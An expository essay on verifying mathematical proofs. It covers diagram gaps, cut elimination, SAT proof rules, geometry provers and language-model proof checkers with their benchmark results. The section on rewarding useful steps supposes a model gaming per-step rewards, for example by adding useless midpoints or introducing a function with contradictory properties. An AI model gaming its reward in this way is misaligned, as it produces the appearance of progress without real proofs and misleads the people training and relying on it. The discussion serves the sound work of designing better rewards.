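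System E exposes the gap because its axiom for adding lengths allows ab + bc = ac only if b is between a and c. The author must therefore first prove that F is between A and C, and can't rely on the drawing to show it. Avigad and colleagues identify the diagram with the facts that the construction guarantees. To illustrate, they take a line through points a and b, with points c and d on opposite sides of it, and let e be the point where the line through c and d crosses the first line. The construction guarantees that e is between c and d. It doesn't determine where e lies relative to a and b, although any drawing will show e in some position, perhaps between them. Similarly, the construction guarantees only that F is on the line AC, not that it is between A and C. Avigad and colleagues prove that E is sound, so E contains no proof that F is always between A and C, because in the example it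 is not.

E would also object to step 1. If AB = AC, the two bisectors are the same line, so they do not meet in a single point. The claim is true in that case, so the gap is harmless here, but a complete proof would have to treat the case separately.

Conditions about position are hard to get right, even for people who design formal systems to handle them. Nathaniel Miller's approach requires the proof to consider every possible arrangement of the figure, which can produce a huge number of cases. John Mumma's earlier system, Eu, instead had rules for deciding which features of a drawing hold in general. In *On the Inconsistency of Mumma's Eu*, Miller showed that Eu is inconsistent, largely because of how it limits case analysis. A checker built on Eu could have applied every rule correctly and still accepted a false theorem.

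Avigad and colleagues quote a mathematician, Wu, who considered it cumbersome to check side conditions every time a proof applies a theorem, and impossible to guarantee that no exceptional case arises. They think Wu overstates the problem, at least for Euclid, whose proofs mostly need only the assumption that the points are in general position. This is weak evidence about research mathematics, where the side conditions are more varied.

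### Pappus's proof, which needs no construction

A related true theorem is that if AB = AC in triangle ABC, then the angles at B and C are equal. In a common textbook proof, X is the point where the bisector of the angle at A meets BC. Triangles ABX and ACX share the side AX, AB equals AC, and the angles between these sides are equal. The triangles are therefore congruent by side-angle-side, so the angles at B and C are equal.

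This proof depends on the existence of the angle's bisector and of a point where the bisector meets BC. Euclid shows how to bisect an angle in Proposition 9, but his argument depends, through Propositions 8 and 7, on Proposition 5, the theorem about the angles at B and C. The textbook proof would therefore be circular if it were inserted into Euclid's *Elements*. The dependency graph shows this circularity only if it includes the bisector's existence as a step.

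Pappus of Alexandria proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal without adding anything to the figure. His proof compares the triangle ABC, where AB equals AC, with the same triangle read in the order ACB. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and the angle at A equals itself. The two readings are therefore congruent by side-angle-side, so the angle at B equals the angle at C. Every line is an inference, and a checker can test whether each one follows.

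Pappus's proof avoids constructions because it cites the side-angle-side theorem, whose own proof uses a construction of sorts. Euclid proves that theorem by imagining one triangle placed on top of the other. Avigad and colleagues turn this into a rule that resembles existential elimination. Under the rule, one may assume a copy of the triangle in the new position, use it to derive facts about objects already in the figure, and then discard it.

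### A function that does not exist

Suppose an AI-written proof of a famous conjecture contains this sentence: "Let f be a function on the real numbers such that (1) f has a slope at every point, (2) f(0) = 0, (3) f(1) = 1, (4) the slope is never greater than 1, and (5) the slope at 0 is 0."

No function has all five properties, although none of them looks suspicious. The function x² lacks only the fourth, and the function x lacks only the fifth. Having all five is impossible for the same reason that a car can't start from rest and cover a mile in one minute without exceeding a mile a minute. For any x between 0 and 1, f(x) is at most x because f starts at 0 and its slope is at most 1. It is also at least x, because otherwise f could not reach 1 in the remaining distance with a slope of at most 1. So f(x) = x from 0 to 1, and its slope at 0 is 1. This contradicts property 5, which requires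 the slope there to be 0.

The rest of the proof may run to 200 steps, each of which validly uses some of the five properties. A checker that examined only these inferences would correctly accept them all. Yet the proof is worthless, because anything can be proved from the same five properties. They imply that 1 = 0, so any two numbers a and b are equal, since a − b = (a − b) · 1 = (a − b) · 0 = 0. The earlier argument that correct steps make a correct proof does not help here, because that argument holds only if every object the proof picks has a value.

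The fault becomes clear when the sentence has to be written as a step. The step's conclusion would be "there is a function with properties 1 to 5", and no correct justification for that exists. If the author instead calls the sentence an assumption, the final result still depends on it, so the proof shows only that the conjecture holds if such a function exists. An ordinary program can detect this extra hypothesis in the last step.

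Whether a checker catches a faulty construction can depend on how the proof is divided into parts. Whoever converts a written proof to the format of *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* must decide where to put "let f be a function such that …". If the five properties of f are listed among the premises of every later part, with no record of where they came from, every part can pass even if no such function exists.

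Constructions can therefore be checked step by step, so long as existence and side conditions count as steps. The checker doesn't have to judge whether constructing f was useful, because a pointless construction only makes a proof longer. According to *Euclid-Omni* (2026), which trains language models on geometry problems, finding the right construction is typically the hardest part of a competition proof. Proving that the constructed object exists may also be hard. In some proofs this step is most of the work, and a proof that omits it can look almost finished.

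## How auxiliary constructions affect the length and discovery of proofs

A checker can judge auxiliary constructions step by step, but most of the evidence suggests that splitting a problem into steps won't reveal which construction to use. This would matter less if proofs could avoid constructions. In pure logic, proofs can avoid even lemmas, but they may then be too long for anyone to write down.

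### Proofs without lemmas

Logicians call the rule that permits lemmas the cut rule. In its simplest form, it combines a proof of A with a proof that A implies B, and concludes B. The lemma A need not appear anywhere in B, so the prover has to come up with it. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that every theorem of pure logic that has a proof with cuts also has one without. Every formula in a cut-free proof is part of the theorem itself, except that the proof may substitute particular terms for variables.

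The obvious way to remove a lemma is to prove it again wherever the proof uses it. Suppose a theorem uses a lemma twice, the lemma's proof uses another lemma twice, and so on through a chain of 30. The last lemma's proof then appears 2³⁰ times, which is more than a billion. In propositional logic, which lacks "for every" and "there is", the growth is at most exponential. In logic that has those expressions, no fixed number of repeated exponentials bounds the growth, according to *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998).

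An example shows why. Suppose a property I holds for 0, and whenever it holds for x, it also holds for x + 1. We want to prove that it holds for 65,536, using only logic and the basic rules of arithmetic. (An axiom of induction would settle this at once, but the example does not include one for I.)

Without lemmas, the proof must go from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on, 65,536 times. It can't skip a step. If it never used the step from 41 to 42, for example, everything it did use would also be true of the property "is at most 41", which 65,536 does not have.

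The proof becomes much shorter if we define x to be *good* when, for every y that has the property I, y + 2ˣ also has it.

- 0 is good, because y + 2⁰ is y + 1.
- If x is good, so is x + 1, because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹.
- If x is good, then 2ˣ has the property I, because we can take y = 0.

So it is enough to show that 16 is good, which takes 16 steps up from 0. The same trick works on goodness. Call x *very good* if, for every good y, y + 2ˣ is good. Four steps show that 4 is very good. It follows that 2⁴ = 16 is good, and therefore that 2¹⁶ = 65,536 has the property I. Each further definition adds another exponential but lengthens the proof only modestly. Neither goodness nor any of the later definitions appears in the statement of the theorem.

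Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov were the first to prove that removing cuts can lengthen a proof this much. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, uses essentially the argument above to show that if the formulas in the lemmas nest their logical symbols to depth d, even the shortest cut-free proof can be as long as a tower of exponentials whose height is d minus a small constant. This nearly matches the best known upper bounds.

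George Boolos's *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984) gives a formula that has a derivation of fewer than 3,280 characters in a system that allows lemmas. A derivation by the method of trees, a cut-free method that some logic courses teach, would take more than 2¹²⁸ characters, a 39-digit number. Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, quotes Boolos's explanation that in cut-free systems we are "unable to appeal to previously established conclusions".

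Heck also describes a later example by Boolos in which a proof that generalises only about numbers needs an unimaginably large number of symbols, even with lemmas. If the proof may also generalise about properties of numbers, it is short enough to write out, and Jeff Ketland has formalised it in the proof assistant Isabelle. The length of a proof can therefore depend on what its lemmas may generalise about.

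All these theorems are artificial. In the exchange to which Heck was replying, the logician Harvey Friedman estimated that the proof about the property I for a tower of eight 2s takes about ten pages with lemmas and would not fit into the solar system without them. But he said that finding a familiar, important theorem with a provable blow-up of this kind was an open issue. Mathematicians use lemmas everywhere, so it is reasonable to expect that most long proofs would become much longer without them, but nobody has proved this for the theorems mathematicians care about.

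### The pigeonhole principle

Pudlak notes that for natural statements, lower bounds on proof length exist only in very weak systems. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle in resolution, a weak system that many automated provers use. The principle says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes.

To state the principle for a computer, let the variable p(i, j) be true if pigeon i is in hole j. A clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a variable or its negation. One group of clauses requires every pigeon to be in some hole, and another requires that no two pigeons share one. The principle is true because no choice of values satisfies all the clauses. Resolution proves this with a single rule, which derives "D or E" from "x or D" and "not x or E". The proof is complete when it reaches the empty clause, which is false because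 it has no alternatives.

In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle must grow exponentially with the number of holes. A resolution proof can reuse any clause it has derived as a lemma, but these clauses can only be about which pigeon is in which hole, and such lemmas are too limited to give a short proof.

Stephen Cook had already found short proofs in extended resolution, which also lets a proof define new variables. Cook's idea was to remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves into the hole that the removed pigeon has left. New variables describe the new arrangement:

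q(i, j) = p(i, j) or (p(i, n) and p(n + 1, j))

This means that pigeon i is now in hole j if it was there already, or if it was in the last hole and the removed pigeon was in hole j. If every pigeon had its own hole before, the same is true now, with one pigeon and one hole fewer. Repeating the construction eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole, which is impossible. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the proof adds 330 variables to the original 110.

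Rebola-Pardo (2023), in *Even shorter proofs without new variables*, calls these proofs "polynomial yet cumbersome" and notes that no exponential lower bound is known for extended resolution on any problem. The difficulty is finding the definitions. Buss and Thapen (2019), in *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables*, knew of no broadly applicable heuristics for introducing useful new variables.

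Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere later found short proofs of the pigeonhole principle that introduce no new variables. They used a stronger rule, which lets a proof add clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones.

### Steps that do not follow from their premises

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of values satisfies every clause in a list. If it finds such values, anyone can check them. If it reports that none exist, it has to supply a proof, which according to Rebola-Pardo can run to petabytes. The programs that check these proofs accept a new clause if it preserves satisfiability. This means that if some choice of values satisfies all the clauses so far, then some choice, possibly a different one, satisfies both them and the new clause.

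That is enough to prove impossibility. If the proof ends with the empty clause, nothing satisfies the final list of clauses. So nothing satisfied the list one step earlier, and so on back to the original clauses.

Definitions depend on this rule. In an example from Buss and Thapen, x is a new variable that stands for "p and q". Three clauses define it: "x or not p or not q", "not x or p" and "not x or q". Because x doesn't appear in the earlier clauses, they can't imply the first of these. But any values that satisfy the earlier clauses also satisfy all three new ones if we set x to true exactly when p and q are both true. The variable must be new for the same reason that a name introduced by existential elimination must be fresh.

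The rule also covers arguments that mathematicians introduce with "without loss of generality". In the pigeonhole problem, a proof may add the clause that pigeon 1 is not in the last hole. The proof doesn't derive this clause from the others, but if pigeon 1 is in the last hole, we can swap it with the last pigeon, and the new arrangement satisfies the original clauses if the old one did. Doing the same for every pigeon except the last leaves n pigeons with n − 1 holes, as in Cook's proof, but without new variables.

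Heule, Kiesl and Biere's rule can only set variables to true or false, so each swap takes many steps. Rebola-Pardo's more general rule carries out swaps directly, so the number of clauses the proof adds grows only as n².

For each such step, the proof must include a witness, which specifies the change of values to make. The checker confirms that the clauses still hold after the change, in time polynomial in the length of the list. Finding a witness is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Programs sometimes succeed anyway. Buss and Thapen cite a solver that found short proofs of the pigeonhole principle automatically, although its search time appears to grow exponentially.

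Whether a step of this kind is allowed depends on the whole list of clauses so far, including which clauses are absent from it, whereas a usual step depends only on a few listed premises. Suppose the only clause so far is "p or q". A proof may add "p", because p could be true, or "not p", because q could be true, but it may not add both. Proving an extra lemma first can therefore make a later step illegal.

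Rebola-Pardo shows how to translate such proofs into a richer logic, in which a formula can express explicitly that it holds after a given change of values. Each conclusion then follows from specific premises again, and the proof has an ordinary dependency graph. Whether a construction can be checked locally may thus depend on the language in which the proof is written.

### How geometry programs find constructions

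Geometry offers the clearest measurements of how much constructions contribute. AlphaGeometry, from 2024, combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules of the form "if X, then Y" until they yield nothing new. It also turns facts about angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations to derive more facts. The engine never adds a point to the figure. If it can't reach the goal, the language model proposes a new point, and the engine starts again on the larger figure. Google DeepMind trained the model on 100 million synthetic problems, made by drawing random figures and using the engine to derive their consequences.

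Researchers usually test geometry provers on a set of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* reports that a deduction engine alone solves 15 of them. With hand-made rules for adding points, AlphaGeometry's engine solved 18. One such rule adds the midpoint of AD if the figure already contains the midpoints of AB and CD. With the language model, AlphaGeometry solved 24.

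Google DeepMind had announced 25 proofs, but one of them is wrong. It relies on three points lying on a line and never proves that they do, possibly because of a bug in the program. The false proof that all triangles are isosceles contains the same kind of mistake. Because of this error, an olympiad gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand. HAGeo's engine also takes certain side conditions, such as three points not being on a line, from a numerical drawing instead of deriving them. Trusting a geometry engine's proof therefore requires trusting both the engine's code and the conditions it takes from the drawing.

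The language model may not have been necessary. Adding points at random and rerunning the engine solved 25 of the 30 problems. HAGeo, the system the paper introduces, solved 28 without any neural network. It draws the figure with numerical coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as a midpoint that lies on an apparently unrelated circle, or three lines that meet in one point. It then adds a random selection of these points and tries again, up to 4,096 times per problem. HAGeo uses the drawing only to choose points, and the engine still has to prove the result. Part of HAGeo's advantage comes from its engine, which runs about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's.

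The 30 problems are also relatively easy. HAGeo's developers collected 409 problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The table shows the share that each method solved. Random points and HAGeo each used 2,048 attempts per problem, and AlphaGeometry used a roughly comparable amount of computation.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
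|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73% | 79% | 88% |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39% | 55% | 78% |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18% | 18% | 41% |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Quadrupling the number of attempts raised the share of problems HAGeo solved from 64 to 70 percent, but it still solved only two of the 22 hardest. Trial and error works only when a fair share of the candidate points are useful.

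AlphaGeometry2, from 2025, uses several language models and shares results between separate searches. TongGeometry combines neural models with a tree search. Both solved all 30 olympiad problems, so this test no longer separates the best systems.

All of these systems find points by guessing one and seeing what follows, not by dividing the problem into smaller problems. They can do this because olympiad geometry uses a small set of constructions, mostly midpoints, reflections, perpendiculars and intersections, and because the engine needs only seconds to try one. A mathematician looking for a new definition has no similar set of options to try.

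One way to get lemmas is cut introduction, which analyses a proof's structure. It reverses Gentzen's procedure by looking for patterns among the terms in a lemma-free proof and constructing lemmas that would generate them. But it needs a lemma-free proof to start from, and for a theorem like Friedman's, that proof would be too large to fit into the solar system.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

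In July 2026 an AI system helped to find a construction that settled the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The construction is very hard to discover but very easy to check. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to take a point with n complex coordinates to another such point. The partial derivatives of these formulas form a square matrix called the Jacobian matrix. If its determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map reverses the original one everywhere.

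Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, Alpöge had found it with the company's language model Fable 5. The map takes (x, y, z) to (a, b, c), where

```
a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

To verify it, we need two calculations. The first is to work out the nine partial derivatives and expand the determinant. All the terms containing x, y or z cancel, which leaves −2. The second is to find two points that the map sends to the same place. For (0, 0, −1/4), only the z in the first formula contributes, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then

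```
a = −13/16 + 9/16        = −1/4
b = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8   = 0
c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2       = 0
```

The result is again (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send this point to two different points, so no inverse exists.

A proof assistant can do the same. The Isabelle proof by Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated July 21, the day after the announcement. It confirms the derivatives, the determinant and a third point with the same image. It also covers every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. It does not cover two dimensions, where the conjecture was still open.

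The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that trying out coefficients by brute force looked highly unlikely to find such a map. The map's formulas have degree 7, so the determinant could have degree up to 18 and 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one. All of these must be zero, but three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

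Tao also showed that the map's mysterious-looking formulas come from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different roots, and any of them can supply the linear factor, which is why three points have the same image. If the two factors share no root, it stays clear which root belongs to which factor when the cubic changes slightly, so the multiplication is locally reversible. The factors must also be restricted so that three ordinary coordinates describe them without gaps. One kind of restriction achieves this, but Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

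Tao set out these three requirements separately and remarked that this makes it possible to build towards each one. This decomposition makes the construction much easier to understand, but Tao was explaining an example that already existed. The requirements describe what a counterexample must do but do not suggest multiplying polynomials.

### Rewarding useful steps

A model needs to learn which constructions to try, and rewarding it for each correct step can't teach it that. Any two different points have a midpoint, so every step that adds one is correct. A figure with 20 points has 190 pairs, and adding all their midpoints can give 210 points, which have 21,945 pairs. The model could keep earning rewards by adding midpoints without ever proving anything.

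It may not be clear whether a construction was useful until the proof is finished. If a geometry problem needs two extra points, the engine fails after the first one, just as it would after a useless point. AlphaGeometry avoids this difficulty by building its training data backwards from finished proofs, where each point can be tested to see whether the proof needed it. This method requires many finished proofs, which an engine can generate for geometry but not for most of mathematics.

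Another option is to reward each step by how much it raises the model's chance of completing the proof. A developer can estimate this by running the model many times each from just before and just after the step. If 2 of 100 attempts succeed without a construction and 30 of 100 succeed with it, the construction's reward is 0.28. A correct but unhelpful midpoint gets a reward of about zero. The estimate is least informative for the hardest problems, because if the model never completes the proof either way, even the decisive construction gets no reward.

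A construction must still be correct, however much progress it makes toward a proof. Introducing a function with contradictory properties would raise the chance of reaching the theorem to almost 100 percent, and so receive nearly the highest possible reward, unless a checker required a proof that the function exists.

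## Steps of written proofs judged by language models

A language model can read a proof from any field of mathematics, including fields for which no proof assistant has a library. When it rejects a proof, it can point to the faulty step and explain the fault. Premise 3 requires that it judge steps reliably, which researchers have to test on proofs that experts have already marked.

The approach grew out of process supervision, which researchers developed in 2022 and 2023. People marked individual steps of a model's solutions as right or wrong, and a second model learned to predict the marks. Fang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Graph of Verification* that such marks are expensive and that the second model may need retraining whenever the models it checks improve.

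Much of the evidence on research-level proofs comes from First Proof, a series of tests organised by mathematicians. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. OpenAI attempted these questions and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems. Thirty experts refereed the 39 resulting proofs, with at least two reports on each.

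### Pseudo-formalization

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, by Slim Barkallah and colleagues, describes a pseudo-formal format that is laid out like a formal proof but written in prose. Each step is a module with its own premises, conclusion and proof. Alongside the dependency graph, a scope forest records which modules are nested inside others and inherit their assumptions.

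The method has four stages.

1. **Translation.** A model rewrites the proof as propositions and lemmas. Its instructions forbid it to repair or strengthen the argument. Separate calls compare each piece with the original, and unfaithful pieces go back for rewriting.
2. **Block verification.** The model checks one module per call. It sees the module, the assumptions the module inherits and the statements of the modules it cites, and it takes those statements as correct.
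3. **Calibration.** Another call reads all the objections, together with a description of how strict to be, and gives a verdict.
4. **Repetition.** The procedure runs k times, and the proof fails if any run finds an error.

In one olympiad solution, an early proposition showed that a set S never contains both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all non-zero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} has the first property but not the second. The block verifier had the proposition and the lemma side by side and caught the mistake.

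Dividing a proof into short modules limits how much a language model must read for each check. Suppose every premise list, conclusion and proof has at most L characters, and modules nest at most D deep. A module then inherits assumptions from at most D others and can cite at most L others, because each citation takes at least one character. For each check, the model therefore reads at most a constant times L(L + D + 1) characters, however long the whole proof is. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of modules. Limiting the length of each check should help, because language models tend to perform worse on longer inputs, but a model can still misjudge a short passage.

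Translation can also introduce errors. The rewriting model may fill a gap without flagging it, so that the checker passes an argument the author never wrote, or it may garble a correct step, so that the checker reports an error that isn't in the original proof. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training AI provers to write in the modular format from the start, which would make the translation unnecessary.

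### Results against whole-proof judging

A checker's recall is the share of real errors it finds, and its precision is the share of its objections that are real errors. Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with the usual alternative, in which the same model reads the whole proof at once.

The first test of pseudo-formalization used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written solutions to 80 problems from olympiads and the Putnam competition, with every step graded. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, pseudo-formalization and the baseline both found around 90 percent of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28 percent fewer correct steps. The comparison favors pseudo-formalization, however, because each of its runs requires about ten block checks as well as the translation and calibration, while a baseline run is a single call.

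Research papers were much harder to check. ArxivMathGradingBench contains 100 papers whose authors later announced a mistake in a particular lemma or theorem, with 109 known mistakes in total. Pseudo-formalization found more of them than whole-proof judging, but both methods missed roughly 40 percent even after eight runs. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known mistake. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never noticed, so the measured precision is a lower bound. Pseudo-formalization also outperformed whole-proof judging with three sizes of GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers.

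The third test, FirstProofGradingBench, uses 16 of the 39 proofs from First Proof's second batch. Thirteen are flawed and three are correct, and the referees found 24 errors. On this test, the checker also had to give the right reason. With GPT-5.5, one run of pseudo-formalization found 66 percent of the errors with a precision of 77 percent, while whole-proof judging found 54 percent with a precision of 76 percent. Further runs raised the share of errors found by pseudo-formalization to 71 percent but barely changed the share found by whole-proof judging.

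A difference of 12 percentage points on 24 errors amounts to about three errors. The test set also leaves out every proof on which the referees disagreed, so it probably contains the clearer cases. Three correct proofs are too few to show how often the method would reject a correct one. A checker that finds seven errors in ten would be useful to a referee, but a proof that passes it may easily contain an error it missed.

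### Steps judged in isolation

Barkallah and colleagues also repeated the Hard2Verify test with parts of their method removed one at a time. Without the faithfulness check, the method did slightly worse and cost about a quarter less. When the model read the whole rewritten proof in a single call instead of verifying it block by block, the method still beat judging the original proof as a whole. Some of the gain therefore comes from rewriting the proof rather than from checking its pieces separately.

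Removing the calibrator's judgement lowered performance more. When the method accepted every objection from the block verifier, it did worse than a plain reading of the whole proof. The calibrator normally dismisses unfounded objections, but it also regrades the original steps and can report errors that the block verifier missed. The full method therefore includes a reading of the whole proof, so its results do not show that a model can certify a proof from local checks alone.

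Two further variants skipped the rewriting and graded each original step in its own call. When each call also showed the full solution, the model flagged errors more cautiously and missed more of them. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall of one run of whole-proof judging. When each call showed only the problem and the single step, results were even worse, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61 after four runs. This is partly because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, which a model cannot detect from that step alone. Most steps in prose also make no sense without definitions and assumptions from earlier in the proof.

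Fang and colleagues tested how much context a checker needs. They began with a task in which the premises of every step are obvious. A triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and each number in the next row is the sum of the two adjacent numbers above it. In half the triangles, one sum had a wrong digit. On triangles with eight starting numbers, which take 28 additions, Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, scored 49.5 out of 100 when it was given the whole calculation and 98.1 when it was given one addition at a time. The score combines accepting correct calculations with finding the first error in wrong ones.

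For solutions in prose, the model checked one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs included in its input. On olympiad problems, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 35.9 to 65.2. The model located the first error in 55 percent of wrong solutions instead of 22 percent, but it also rejected 20 percent of correct solutions instead of 10 percent. A rival method, PARC, first uses a model to extract the minimal premises of each step. On a set of easier problems, PARC scored 66.5 with the same model, against 72.7 when all the earlier text was included. PARC scored lower because if the extraction leaves out a premise, the checker reports a gap that is not in the proof. This explanation is likely to hold for newer models too, although the ones tested are old and small by now.

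### Making the checker expand each step

Yifeng Sun's *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* has a model write out the missing reasoning in a proof instead of asking whether it can see a mistake. Every step starts as "open". The model expands it, following the proof's approach, and sorts what it uses into statements from the proof, results from outside it, and routine background such as algebra. A step becomes "verified" only if the expansion is complete and every outside result has either a proof or a precise source. It becomes "flawed" only if the model identifies a specific false statement or invalid inference and a second examination confirms it. The proof passes when every step is verified, and fails if the model makes no progress in five successive attempts.

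Sun tested this on 21 AI-written proofs from the first round of First Proof. Experts had judged 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. The table gives averages over three trials. To get credit for rejecting an invalid proof, a checker also had to identify a faulty step.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof with strict instructions | 7.3 | 8 |
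| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, expanding every step | 8 | 10 |

The step-expanding agent accepted none of the ten invalid proofs, but ten is too few to estimate its error rate well. A checker that accepted one invalid proof in four would still reject all ten about 6 percent of the time. Repeating the trial on the same proofs does not enlarge the sample. Reading one sentence at a time also gave 18 correct verdicts out of 21, with one more false acceptance and one fewer false alarm, so it is unclear whether the elaborate record-keeping helped.

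Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked, in one prompt, to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. The First Proof material is public, and Sun suspects that it influenced the model's training. If it did, the result is weak evidence that Gemini can check new proofs, but otherwise a single good prompt did better than the whole procedure. The conference version, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, claims more cautiously that the tests "suggest" that expanding steps and controlling outside sources are indispensable.

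All three false alarms came from unstated conventions. One proof concerned a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group. Specialists assume such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, but the general definition does not require this, so the agent did not assume it. The agent accepted the proof after Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix described only as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, although experts assume that matrices of this kind have none.

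If every step must list all its premises, the agent was right to object, and the proofs needed one more line. A mathematician in the field would find the objections pedantic. A checker could avoid such objections by starting from a list of the field's conventions, but someone would have to write and check that list, because a false convention would let wrong proofs through.

### Verifiers trained on whole proofs

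The strongest alternative to splitting a proof into steps is to train a model to judge the whole proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that scores complete proofs and provides the reward for training a model that writes them. Another model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the verifier's criticisms are sound.

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a large test for such judges, with 888 AI-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams, and experts' verdicts and comments on them. They kept proofs on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts, so the set is harder than a random sample. The table's last column gives a score out of 100 for invalid proofs, with full marks only for a rejection that finds the errors the experts found.

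| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 73% | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 39% | 32 |

The models that accept nearly all valid proofs also accept most invalid ones. Models often reject a bad proof for the wrong reason, so their scores for identifying the reason are lower than their rejection rates. This weakens the claim that they can tell an author what to fix. In a comparison of eleven models on qualifying-exam problems, those that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to be worse at accepting valid ones.

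Kong and colleagues then trained a model with 35 billion parameters as a verifier, using about 2,000 expert annotations. On 94 held-out proofs, the untrained verifier accepted 76 percent of the valid ones and rejected 52 percent of the invalid ones. Rewarding it for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts helped it detect errors. After more difficult proofs were added, most of them wrong, it rejected 80 percent of invalid proofs but accepted only 57 percent of valid ones. To correct this, they added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions. The final version reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof valid every time. It accepted 79 percent of valid proofs and rejected 85 percent of invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 63 percent and rejected 80 percent.

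A small trained judge can thus outperform a much larger untrained one, at least on proofs like those it trained on. When grading the benchmark, the trained judge is given a reference solution, which would not exist for a new theorem. Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization only with untrained judges, so their results do not show whether splitting a proof works better than training the judge. The two methods can be combined by training a model to check modules.

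The chance that a proof that passes is valid depends on how many of the submitted proofs are wrong. If half are valid, a proof that passes a verifier with Kong's rates has an 84 percent chance of being valid. If only one in ten is valid, which is plausible for attempts at open problems, the chance falls to 37 percent, because the verifier wrongly accepts more proofs than there are valid ones among all those submitted.

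More recent tests of AI graders show a similar trade-off. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), a study of research-level problems, introduced a structured grading procedure that cut false acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but it also raised false alarms and did not improve overall agreement with human graders. False alarms can be rare on familiar material. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 errors that a version of Claude Opus had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer human one and flagged a case as missing when the proof did not need it.

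### Which errors get through

Kong and colleagues sorted the errors in the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. The most common, with 51 cases, were unjustified leaps, which are nontrivial claims made without an argument. Another 15 were miscalculations, 14 were incomplete arguments, 11 were misreadings of the problem, and 11 were references to the wrong earlier step. Only one was a misapplied theorem. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as an error.

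These counts do not show that models are good at catching misapplied theorems, because such errors were rare to begin with. In a companion test of proof writing, they accounted for only 3 of the 271 failed proofs by two models. To know which kinds of error a checker tends to miss, one would need to know how many of each kind were in the proofs it checked.

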